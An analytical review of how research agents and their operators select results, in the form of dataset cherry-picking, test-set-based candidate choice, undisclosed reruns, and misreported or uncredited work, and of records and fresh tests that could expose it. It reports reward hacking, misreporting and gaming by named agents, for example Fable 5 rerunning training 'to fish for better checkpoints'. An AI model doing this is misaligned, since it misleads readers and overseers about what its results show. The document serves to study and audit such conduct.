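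Operators who need one particular answer are limited by more than money. A paper mill can publish whichever of 18 questions gives a significant result, but a company that wants to show that its own tutoring programme raises maths scores gains nothing from a false positive about school meals. It would have to try other districts or metrics instead. Suitable datasets may run out, and four closely correlated metrics can amount to only about two independent attempts. A disclosure rule should therefore restrain operators with a fixed claim more than those who will publish any significant result.

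### Does disclosure move selection upstream?

At these prices, an operator could afford to search among projects instead of specifications, but that doesn't show that operators would. The best human evidence would be a count of the projects researchers abandoned before and after a new disclosure rule took effect.

Research on preregistration partly answers this question. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook, Hartley and Heyes, 2024) compared nearly 16,000 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. Preregistration alone made no meaningful difference to the pattern of results, but trials with a complete pre-analysis plan, which sets out the analysis in detail beforehand, showed significantly less p-hacking.

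This suggests that a detailed commitment can reduce selection at the analysis stage, although careful researchers may simply be more likely to write a full plan. The comparison provides little evidence about displacement because it used published trials and could not count the trials each group had started and dropped. Researchers with strict plans could have abandoned more of their disappointing trials and still shown less p-hacking in their published results.

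None of the experiments described above measured displacement in research agents. In each one, the experimenters fixed the question and the dataset before the agents began, so an agent that did not get the desired result could not switch to another project. The experiments show that agents can select among specifications under pressure, but not what share of all selection is of this kind.

The safeguards in those experiments would also do little to stop an operator from selecting among projects. The operator could ask 18 agents to each carry out an honest multiverse analysis, then publish only one. No agent would receive an improper request to refuse, and an auditor who read any single transcript would find nothing wrong.

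An experiment on displacement would have to let agents or their operators choose projects. Researchers could give every operator the same budget, the same reward for a significant finding and the same 50 datasets, none containing a real effect. They would let half the operators publish a single specification, require the other half to publish a complete multiverse, and secretly log every project started. If the multiverse requirement shifted selection from specifications to projects, the second group would start and drop more projects than the first.

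Counting false positives would show whether that movement cancelled the benefit. In the model with 80% shared variance, the rule cuts the false positive rate per project from about 28% to 5%, so operators would need to run nearly six times as many projects to publish as many false positives as before. With any smaller increase, the rule would still reduce the total, even though some selection had moved where readers could not see it.

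## What have research agents been found doing before the analysis stage?

The persona experiments gave each agent a question and a dataset. A few other studies let agents choose their own test data, metrics or research direction, then compared the finished papers with the agents' code and trace logs.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can go from an idea to a finished paper without human help. Luo and colleagues invented a task so that no language model could have memorised it. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes that may or may not satisfy a hidden rule, for example that it has exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that predicts which sequences satisfy the rule. Because the researchers controlled the rule, the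 data and the difficulty, they could test for one kind of bad practice at a time.

Both systems date from early 2025 or before and ran on the language models of that period. Luo and colleagues had to replace one of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because its developer was retiring it. The percentages reported for these systems are therefore a poor guide to how often current agents do the same things.

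### Picking the easy datasets

In the first probe, Luo and colleagues asked each system to pick four of 20 datasets for testing its method. The datasets ranged from easy to hard, but their names were random five-letter codes that hid their difficulty. The researchers also shuffled the list before every run. One version of the prompt gave each dataset an invented "state of the art", the best score that earlier methods had supposedly reached. Harder datasets had lower scores. The other version left the scores out.

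Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist v2 generate 1,000 research ideas with the scores and 1,000 without them. Only about a third of the ideas named their datasets (350 with the scores and 308 without).

| Difficulty of the chosen datasets | Prior best scores shown | Prior best scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
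| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

A system that ignored difficulty would have about 20% in every row. The AI Scientist v2 came close to that when it didn't have the scores, but it chose easy datasets almost half the time when it did.

Agent Laboratory, by contrast, usually took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. It did this in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, and removing the scores hardly changed the rate (80%). Picking four datasets at random would produce the first four about once in 4,845 runs.

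Luo and colleagues stopped the runs before any experiment took place, so neither system was selecting datasets by its own results, and the 16 that a system passed over are not hidden attempts. But The AI Scientist v2 used other people's results to predict which datasets would easily give a high score, and this can still mislead readers. An accuracy of 95% sounds impressive to someone who doesn't know that the dataset was among the easiest of 20. A complete multiverse on the four chosen datasets would not correct that impression. The bias helps a paper less if it claims to beat earlier methods, because an easy dataset with a high prior score leaves little room for improvement.

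### Swapping the data and the metric

The second probe tested for leakage, which happens when a system trains its method on the test data. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set, so a method that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will agree with only 80% or 70% of them. A score well above that suggests that the method was trained on the flipped labels.

They found no leakage in 20 runs of each system, but they did find undisclosed changes to the data. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one run and a synthetic dataset it had made in another, and neither run's paper mentioned it. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or synthetic data in five runs, and its papers did not always mention it.

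Four of those five runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, far above the ceiling, so a careful reader who knew about the flipped labels would have been suspicious. The fifth reported 80.3%, which looks normal against a ceiling of 80%. If a system tests on a random 1,000 of the 10,000 test items, the share of wrong labels in that sample can easily differ by a percentage point from the share in the full set.

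According to Agent Laboratory's log, it used the synthetic data to speed up training or prototyping. If convenience was the only reason, this was not upstream selection, because no result influenced the choice. Luo and colleagues suspect that results did play a part, since the systems' internal feedback seems to favour quick routes to high performance. Either way, a paper that names one dataset but reports results from another is untruthful, so our assumption of an honest report excludes it. If an agent instead scored 60% on the full dataset, switched to a smaller one, scored 80% and correctly named the smaller one in its paper, every statement in the paper would be true, but the choice of dataset would be upstream selection.

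For the third probe, Luo and colleagues invented two equally reasonable metrics. Both are weighted accuracies,

Σ C(S_i) × 1[prediction i is correct] / Σ C(S_i)

where the indicator 1[…] is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. For the first metric, C is the number of different shapes in sequence S_i, and for the second it is the number of different colours. By mislabelling test sequences with many shapes, Luo and colleagues could lower the shape metric more than the colour metric. Mislabelling sequences with many colours had the opposite effect. With a simple baseline method, the two metrics came out at 68.0% and 71.5% in the first case and at 66.6% and 61.6% in the second. An agent that wanted to look good would switch to whichever metric was higher.

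Agent Laboratory didn't do this. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it was the less flattering one. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs. In another 16 it reported neither and used substitutes such as the F1 score (another common accuracy measure), the training loss or a metric of its own.

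Luo and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of deliberate misuse. A choice that depends on the order of words in a prompt is arbitrary, but it does not favour good results on average. The substitute metrics are more worrying, because the experiment was designed to detect a preference between two known metrics, not to test whether a substitute looked better than either.

### Choosing the winner by its test score

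The last probe found clear selection by results. Both systems try several candidate experiments in each project, each with its own plan, code and results, and an automated scoring step picks which one to develop further or report. In machine learning, researchers are supposed to choose among candidates using training data and a separate validation set, and to use the test set only once, at the end. Otherwise the winner's test score will be partly luck.

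Luo and colleagues picked five candidates from each of 20 projects that ranked in the same order on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A scoring step that ignored the test set would make the same choices as before.

| Candidate that the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
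|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results in about half of the 200 trials with reversed test scores, and in none of the 200 trials with the original scores.

The reversal is artificial. In an ordinary project, the candidate that does best in validation will often do best on the test set too, so the system would pick it either way. The probe therefore shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how often they change it in normal use.

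The damage also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose five candidates each have a true accuracy of 70%. The best of five standard normal draws is 1.16 on average, so on a test set of 10,000 items, where the standard error is 0.46 percentage points, the winner's score would be inflated by about half a point. With 500 items, the inflation would be about 2.4 points. Both figures treat the candidates' errors as independent, but the candidates share a test set, so the true inflation from this source would be smaller. Half a point matters mainly when a paper claims an improvement of about that size, and many machine-learning papers compete over small margins.

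If the paper reported a complete multiverse for the winning candidate, every specification would use the same lucky test set, and the four losing candidates would stay hidden. The developers created this opportunity by giving the scoring step access to the test results, so the language model did not have to look for it. A newer system built the same way would have the same flaw, even if its percentages were different.

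### Rerunning an experiment until it looks better

Much newer agents have also selected by results, and their transcripts show that they knew they were doing so. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. It tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agent has never seen. The recent paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), further trains a language model by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, cut them off from the internet and told them to beat a strong existing baseline.

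Neither agent came close to SDPO. When their progress stalled, both started repeating nearly identical training runs. Because training is partly random, repeated runs end with slightly different scores, and the best of them can make a useless method look useful. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training).

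*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a study of integrity problems in agents' papers, reports that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset. Possibly no single model achieved all of those scores, and this selection inflates scores more than choosing the best run overall. Suppose an agent trains the same useless method 10 times and tests every run on four datasets, with independent chance errors that have a standard deviation of one point. The best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the agent has to pick a single run by its average over the four datasets, the standard deviation of that average is half a point, so the expected inflation is about 0.8 points. If it can pick a different run for each dataset, the expected inflation is about 1.5 points.

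The two agents disclosed very little of this. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and only for some metrics, while Sol's did not mention them at all.

After Epoch's corrections, Fable 5 had no improvement left. Sol's method, on a generous reading, achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. That drop includes the correction for speed, so it does not show how much the reruns alone contributed. Owen and Bye add that even the remaining gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

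They call the reruns likely reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. They also say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherent behaviour. A reader of the paper would be misled equally in all three cases.

Like the choice of metric, the reruns count as upstream selection only if the multiverse leaves them out, as it would if it took the chosen checkpoints as given. A multiverse that included every training run would reveal them.

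Epoch also tested two later models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 chose among approaches by their results, whereas Astra failed to credit earlier work, a problem that reporting the number of attempts would not have corrected.

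### Agents that dropped their best claims

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found nearly the opposite behaviour. Its research team gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each and a budget of $3,000. One question was about the personas a language model can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar data. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and rejected both.

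The team read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The log analysis took more than a hundred hours, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team. Subagents, which the main agent starts for smaller tasks, invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent caught all five errors before the final draft.

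This surprised many of the collaborators, because seven of the 11 had predicted, before seeing any results, that the agents would p-hack or cherry-pick. The agents also had a reason to exaggerate, because the AI reviewer they consulted kept rejecting their drafts, but they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The agent working on personas gave up its planned headline finding after an early test showed no effect. It later ran a fair comparison against a rival method, with the same training budget for each, and the result overturned its new headline finding too.

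According to a footnote, some collaborators disagreed with the verdict of no significant reward hacking, arguing that settling too early on a negative result is similar to reward hacking. The team's definition excluded this because it covered only papers that mislead a reviewer into giving a high score with an attractive but unsupported result.

The objection has some merit. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. It still had 110 hours of its original time left, and its early tests were too small to support that conclusion. If a quick test has a 30% chance of detecting an idea that works, an agent that drops ideas after one failed test will drop 70% of the good ones.

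That is upstream selection as defined here, because the agents chose among hypotheses by their results, even though the choice made their papers less attractive. Dropping good ideas after weak tests produces false negatives, whereas hidden attempts normally produce false positives. A complete multiverse of the final negative result would look robust in either case. David Africa, one of the expert reviewers, wrote that the results in the personas paper "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", although he did not accuse the agent of hiding anything.

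An agent can also drop an idea without concealing it. The second agent seems to have reported several of its failures in its paper, since its own final review describes the finding as a null result over six hand-designed statistics. Readers who know that six approaches failed can judge how far to generalise.

InnovationEval and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reached different conclusions, and the difference in models does not fully explain why. The latter repeated one of its experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had rerun its training for Epoch without disclosing it. This time Sol registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. The agents' different goals are a plausible explanation. Epoch's agents had to beat a number, and more reruns reliably produce a higher number. An agent that has to satisfy a reviewer with a whole paper has no equally simple way to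 cheat. But each study covers only a handful of runs, and their instructions and software also differed, so this remains a guess.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Into the Unknown*, a larger benchmark that Kim and colleagues published in 2026, agents write follow-up papers to recent work in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents attempted 15 tasks each, and an AI judge checked each of the 135 papers against the agent's files. Only 21 papers passed the integrity check, though most of the failures were not selection.

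Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed the judge's verdicts and found that papers most often failed the criteria that compare a paper with the work behind it. Commentators have tended to describe such failures more broadly, as fabrication.

| What the judge checked | Share of checks that failed |
|---|---|
| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace back to recorded outputs | 38% |
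| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it had stated beforehand | 27% |
| The paper compares its method with an honest baseline | 8% |
| The paper does not report selectively | 5% |
| The code contains no hard-coded results | 1% |

In a typical failure, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or 10 repetitions when the agent had run nine.

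Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. After they set aside settings and other numbers that were not results, 158 were traceable to the right source and 53 were not. Of those 53, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and six were missing from the files. Because the sample was not evenly drawn, they reweighted it to represent all the numbers in the papers, which put the share of untraceable numbers that came from the wrong source at 81%.

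One paper, for example, reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method, but the figure came from the baseline. A third gave the overhead of a quantum circuit as 1.57, and the only match in the agent's files was the time a step had taken, in seconds.

These errors are misreporting rather than upstream selection. Replacing the wrong numbers with the right ones fixes misreporting, but it can't fix upstream selection, where every number in the paper is already right and the missing results mislead the reader. A complete and truthful multiverse contains no misattributed numbers by definition, so these errors are separate from the problem of hidden attempts.

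The categories can overlap. Some of the wrong numbers were single results that a paper presented as the average of several repetitions. If an agent had picked the best repetition, it would have both selected by results and mislabelled the number. Innocent mix-ups should make the agent's method look worse about as often as better, so the direction of the errors could help to distinguish them from selection. But the labels record only where each number came from, not the direction of the error.

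Selective reporting may also be more common than the 5% in the table suggests, because the judge could find only what was in the files, and an agent that deleted or overwrote an unsuccessful run would leave little evidence. Some of the agents that failed to follow their stated method may have changed it after seeing results, which would be peeking, while others may have lost track of their plan.

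The overall pass rate is also uncertain because it depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, it passed 12, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. Astra was also one of the nine agents and had the best record, with 11 passes out of 15. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, though, so Astra's lead probably doesn't come only from favouring its own work. Six of the nine agents had no passes, which suggests that misreporting varies greatly between models and may decline as they improve.

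### When the operator does the choosing

In the cases described so far, the selection took place inside a run. The agent chose the datasets or repeated the training, or a scoring step in its software picked the winner. The trace log could record any of these. When an operator selects among finished runs, no single run's log will contain the choice.

Honest researchers also select by results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two initial trial runs on the same papers with the model's reasoning switched off. The researchers thought the results too weak to send to the original authors for review, so those authors graded only the later papers. The paper reports this selection, along with an extended deadline and a request that the agents rewrite their papers more clearly, so readers can take it into account.

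Some systems require their operators to choose which projects continue. Luo and colleagues describe two, Carl and Zochi, in which human experts must approve each project before the experiments, before the write-up and after the paper is finished. In 2025, a paper by Carl passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and one by Zochi was accepted at ACL, a major language-technology conference. These checks probably improve the papers, but at the second and third, the experts have seen the results and can drop a disappointing project. The accepted papers are therefore weak evidence of what the agents would produce without that choice.

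The AI Scientist v2 also had a success of this kind. Its developers submitted three of its manuscripts for blind review at a 2025 ICLR workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The number of submissions is public, so readers know that one of the three succeeded.

But submission is the last step, so to judge how reliably the system writes acceptable papers, a reader would also need to know how many ideas it generated, how many became complete manuscripts, and who chose the three that were submitted. If people chose them, the result depends partly on their judgement, whereas selection by the software would be part of the system's ability, and other users could expect the same help.

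Suppose one draft in 10 is good and has a 60% chance of acceptance, while the rest have a 5% chance. An operator that submits three drafts at random has a 28% chance of at least one acceptance. A second operator that generates 30 drafts, recognises the three good ones and submits only those has a 94% chance. The second operator's drafts are no better on average, and one picked at random would still have about a 10% chance of acceptance. Both operators can truthfully report three submissions, but a fair account of the second operator's system would have to include the other 27 drafts.

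## Which records or fresh tests would reveal what was tried and dropped?

A reader can count those 27 unsubmitted drafts only if someone recorded them, preferably before the operator knew which drafts were good. Registries, data holders and the agents' own software can all keep such records. The records need to cover the work that the operator abandoned, because a log can match every line of code in a published multiverse and still leave out 19 other projects.

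### Registering 20 plans and reporting one

Preregistration works best against changes within a study. Goldacre and colleagues could find switched outcomes in clinical trials only because the trial researchers had registered the original ones. If the tutoring team registers a study of reading scores and then publishes one about maths, anyone who looks up the registration can see the change.

Preregistration works less well when whole studies go unreported. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, describes a practice he calls overissuing, in which researchers register many very similar experiments and report only the successful ones. Every published study then has a genuine, dated plan. But an operator that registers 20 independent studies of effects that don't exist, each tested at the 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Yamada points out that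 editors and reviewers will have trouble noticing because they don't know what else the researcher has registered.

Overissuing does leave 19 other registrations behind, which is more evidence than an unregistered project leaves. A reader can find and count them if they are public and all under one name. An operator can prevent this by spreading its plans over several accounts or keeping the unused ones private. Registries could therefore expose much of this selection if they linked every plan to the operator behind it.

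The other main method Yamada describes is PARKing, or "pre-registering after the results are known". The researcher finishes the experiment first and then writes a plan that fits it. The registry's timestamp accurately dates the plan but not the experiment. Dates on the data files don't help either, since anyone can change them by resetting a computer's clock. Peer review of the plan may stop some cases, because the old data become useless if a reviewer asks for a different protocol. Agents weaken that protection, since an operator whose agents can finish a study within hours can run the revised protocol before resubmitting the plan.

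Yamada expected well-funded laboratories to use these methods most easily, because the methods waste a lot of data. That expense was a reasonable barrier in 2018, but agents can now run 18 multiverses for about $1,000.

A team that collects its own data can rule out PARKing by computing a short cryptographic fingerprint of the registered plan and using it to set the random order in which participants receive the treatments. Unless the team falsifies the records, data collected in that order can't be older than the plan. But an operator could do the same for 20 plans, so this does nothing about overissuing.

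### Asking what came before the plan

A registration form can also include a field for earlier attempts, as Vaccaro (2026) proposes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. The proposed form is for behavioural experiments in which AI agents are the participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. Researchers would have to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether any early results influenced their hypotheses. They would also confirm that they had not started collecting data.

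To show what an undisclosed search can do, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 specifications, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check. If there is no effect and the models' errors are independent, three models chosen in advance will all give results in the predicted direction 12.5% of the time. With six models to choose from, at least three will give such results 66% of the time.

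The form would be easy to adapt for research agents, though Vaccaro did not write it for them. The field on earlier attempts would list the questions, datasets and metrics that the agent had tried, and any results it had seen, before the operator filed the plan. This would expose hidden attempts made while developing one study, but not those in the operator's other studies unless the form also asked about them.

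Vaccaro also defends preregistration for cheap experiments. Horton and colleagues had argued that its benefit is hard to see when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes researchers likely to try alternatives that readers never see. She adds that reviewers of existing literature, who can also re-analyse their material with little effort, now widely endorse registration. She does not consider open code a substitute, because publishing the final code makes only the final procedure reproducible and leaves out the prompts and models that the researchers tried first.

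The field relies on honesty, which is its weak point. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie, although a dated statement makes lying riskier. Yang and Chen had the same concern about asking companies how many models they had tested. Research agents have one advantage over people because their software could fill in the field from the trace log.

### Accepting a study before its results exist

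Journals can also remove one of the main reasons for dropping a study by offering Registered Reports. Reviewers assess the question and methods before anyone knows the results, and the journal commits to publishing the study however it turns out. That commitment removes the most common reason that researchers with studies in the TESS archive gave for not writing up a null result. Chris Chambers, who chairs the Registered Reports committee at the Center for Open Science, argues that it also gives authors an incentive to tell the most accurate story instead of the most beautiful one.

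In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. They think less publication bias and fewer false positives in the Registered Reports plausibly explain part of the difference.

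One reply is that the two groups may have tested different hypotheses. Researchers may choose this format for ideas they doubt, or to check someone else's finding. Nosek and Lakens (2014), in *Registered Reports*, introduced an early collection in which the successful proposals were all replications. Some arithmetic shows how much this reply can explain. If a share π of the hypotheses are true, the studies detect true effects 90% of the time and nobody selects by results, the share of positive results is

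0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)

For the Registered Reports, a 44% rate of positive results implies that about 46% of the hypotheses were true. The formula cannot produce the ordinary papers' 96%, because it reaches only 90% even when every hypothesis is true. Higher rates are possible because Scheel and colleagues also counted partial support as positive. Two independent tests of a true hypothesis, each with 80% power, will produce at least one success 96% of the time, but nearly every hypothesis in the ordinary papers would still have to be true. Differences in the hypotheses tested probably explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it.

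*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 Registered Reports to two similar ordinary papers and also found fewer supported hypotheses in the Registered Reports. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but nobody can match papers on how likely their hypotheses were to be true.

An operator can still select results before submitting a proposal, for instance by running 20 pilot studies and proposing the one that worked. This helps little if the accepted study collects new data, because a fluke from the pilot has only a 5% chance of passing again. But if the study uses data the operator already has, the operator may have already run the proposed analysis on it as a pilot. A journal reviewing such a proposal therefore needs to know whether the operator has seen the data.

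### Who opened the data, and when

With existing data, file dates cannot show whether the plan came before the analysis. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* warns that researchers can easily backdate a plan, and it suggests asking whoever administers the dataset to document when the researchers received it.

Scott and Kline (2019), in *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout*, propose that data archives routinely log each access, much as a library logs who has borrowed a book, so that researchers can prove they registered their plan before they opened the data. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* describes an electronic version that records who accessed which data and when. The registration would link to every co-author's access history, because otherwise one member of a team could look at the data and tell another what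 to register.

Checkout logs mainly expose peeking, but they can also reveal hidden datasets and metrics. Suppose the tutoring operator requests records from five districts and publishes results from one, or requests course grades and teachers' ratings and reports only the state test. Comparing the log with the paper would show which data the operator obtained but left out. The operator may not have analysed those data, since researchers often request more than they use, but a reviewer could ask about them.

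Questions are harder to recover from such a log. After one checkout, an agent can test thousands of questions on the same file, and the log will still contain a single entry.

The system also needs someone to control access to the data. Anyone can download NHANES, the health survey behind so many formulaic papers, and there is no way to check whether a new user already has a copy from a colleague. The language model behind a research agent may also have been trained on published results from a popular dataset. Its operator could then have a clean checkout record even though the model's training data included which associations are significant.

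Without such a log, researchers can only give their word. Dujols, Klein and colleagues (2024) had obtained at least some of the data for their Registered Report, *Test-Retest Reliability of the STRAQ-1*, before it was accepted, but they certified that they had not observed any of those data. The reviewing platform puts such cases in a separate category, Level 3, so readers at least know that they are relying on a promise.

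### What an auditor can find in one run

An agent's trace log contains much more detail than a registry or a data archive. It can include the datasets the agent passed over, the metrics it computed and the training runs it repeated. Luo and colleagues tested how much this extra detail helps an auditor.

They assembled 200 projects for each of four problems, half with the problem and half without. The projects came from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the two systems they had already probed. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looked for one named problem at a time, with instructions on how to recognise it. It had only the paper in one condition, and the paper, logs and code in the other.

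| Problem | Detected from the paper alone | False alarms from the paper alone | Detected with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results after testing | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51.4%, barely better than chance, to 74.0%. Of the four problems, selecting results after testing is the closest to upstream selection. For that problem, the logs and code more than doubled the detection rate and hardly changed the false alarm rate.

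An editor should still be careful with the flags, because the problem may be rarer among real submissions than in the test, where half the projects had it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers reported results that were selected after testing. At the error rates from the test, the auditor would flag 67 of them and 243 of the other 900, so about four flags in five would be wrong. The audit can help decide which papers a person should examine, but it is much too inaccurate for rejecting papers automatically. A newer model would probably do better than this one from 2025, as long as the evidence is in the log.

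The logs may be incomplete. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss misuse that the logs never recorded. Their test also shows how easy logs are to alter. Because training on test data was too rare in the real projects, they added it to the code by hand and edited the logs to match. An operator could also edit a log to delete a failed experiment. To prevent this, a third party could store each entry as the agent produces it.

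Outsiders often have no log to audit. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a survey, which found that developers of AI scientist systems seldom release the traces and intermediate outputs needed to check a result. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every paper by such a system.

An auditor who wants to find dropped work has to start from the agent's files and check which results never reached the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a tool that works in the opposite direction, taking each number in a paper and looking for its source in the files. When it certified a number, human readers agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But a hidden attempt has no number in the paper, so this kind of tool will miss it.

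Even a complete and unaltered log covers only one run. The operator may have run its other projects on other machines, through other accounts or with another company's model. Requiring a log with each submission doesn't reveal those projects, because the operator never submits them.

### A ledger for the whole operator

These gaps all arise because each record covers a single study, dataset or run, while the operator chooses among projects. Operators should therefore keep a ledger of every project they start, recording why each one ended, how much computing it used and the date when a human or agent first saw outcomes. The tutoring operator's ledger might look like this.

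| Project | Started | Outcomes first seen | Reason for stopping | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring and reading | 3 March | 3 March | No effect | $56 |
| Tutoring and maths | 4 March | 4 March | Published | $61 |
| School meals and attendance | 4 March | Never | No access to the data | $4 |
| Class size and maths | 5 March | 5 March | Low priority | $52 |

The school meals project is not an attempt, because it ended before anyone saw an outcome. The class size project counts regardless of the "low priority" label, because the operator had already seen the result. That makes three attempts. If the published multiverse has a joint p-value of 0.03, the chance that at least one of three independent null projects would get a p-value that low is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%.

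An outsider can compare the column for computing costs with the operator's bill. These four projects cost $173. If the operator's bill for the month was $1,000, the remaining $827 could have paid for 14 more multiverse assessments at the median price of $56. The operator may have spent the money on something else, but would have to explain what.

The FDA's list of drug trials, the TESS archive of survey experiments and Arena's records of private model tests come close to this. In each case, an outside body controls something the researchers need (drug approval, survey participants or votes). An operator that runs agents on public data needs only computing power, so the companies that sell it may be the only outsiders who could confirm the ledger. They could not do so for an operator that runs open models on its own machines.

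The ledger would also fail if an operator entered 20 questions as one project called "education". To prevent that, the software would have to add a row whenever an agent computed a result for a new question, dataset or metric. The ledger also can't reveal selection that no single operator carries out, as when many teams each test one predictor of depression and only the successful ones publish.

Keeping the ledger would take little extra work, since the agents' software already records most of what goes in it. Reading full logs takes much longer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports more than a hundred hours of log reading for only two research questions. A reader could check a ledger of 20 rows in a few minutes, and an auditor would need to open the full logs for only a few suspicious rows.

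Confidentiality is a more serious objection. A company may not want competitors to know which ideas failed, and a university team may worry that someone will take an idea it has set aside. The operator could deposit each row sealed with a registry, which would publish only the number of rows. That number is enough for the rough correction above. Better corrections, such as shuffling every dataset or deflating a Sharpe ratio, also need the results of the dropped projects, so an auditor bound to secrecy would have to see them.

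The ledger might also discourage exploration. If readers discount a finding for every other row, an operator has a reason to avoid ideas that will probably fail, or to test them where the ledger won't record them. In Henry's model, forced disclosure can leave society worse off when it reduces the amount of research. Vaccaro answers a similar worry about preregistration by saying that researchers may explore as much as they like, provided they label the result as exploratory and confirm it in a separate study. This seems right for the ledger too, because a claim that passes a proper test on new data needs no discount for earlier attempts.

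### Testing the claim on new data

A fresh test works without any record of earlier attempts. If the operator fixes the analysis in advance and the new data are independent of all the earlier work, a false claim has a 5% chance of passing, however many attempts came before. The number of attempts affects only which claim gets tested.

Passing a fresh test can greatly increase a reader's confidence in a result. In an earlier example, only one in 20 of an operator's questions had a real effect behind it, and a first success left a 46% chance that the effect was real. A second success on new data, with the same 80% power, raises that chance to 93%.

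The new sample has to be large enough, though. Selection inflates published estimates, so a sample sized to detect the published effect may be too small. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. In the antidepressant trials, the average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 across all trials. A new trial planned around 0.41 would need 75% more patients to have the intended power to detect an effect of 0.31. With too few patients, a real effect might fail the test and be mistaken for a fluke.

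A fresh test can use existing data. Mroczek (2019), in *Challenges in Pre-Registration and Applying Open Science Principles*, suggests setting aside part of a dataset for confirmation. *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis* proposes a way to enforce a similar split, in which the organisation that controls the dataset first releases only a subset. The researcher explores the subset, writes an analysis script and files it in a public registry before receiving the full data.

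The final test should leave out any data the researcher has already explored. Suppose a researcher tries 20 false claims on a fifth of the data and registers the best one. That claim has the usual 5% chance of passing a test on the other four-fifths, but about a 19% chance on the full dataset, which includes the data used to choose it.

Many public datasets keep growing, so new data can provide a fresh test even though none of the existing data can be held back. The tutoring team could register its multiverse analysis now and run it on next year's pupils, whose scores no person or language model can have seen.

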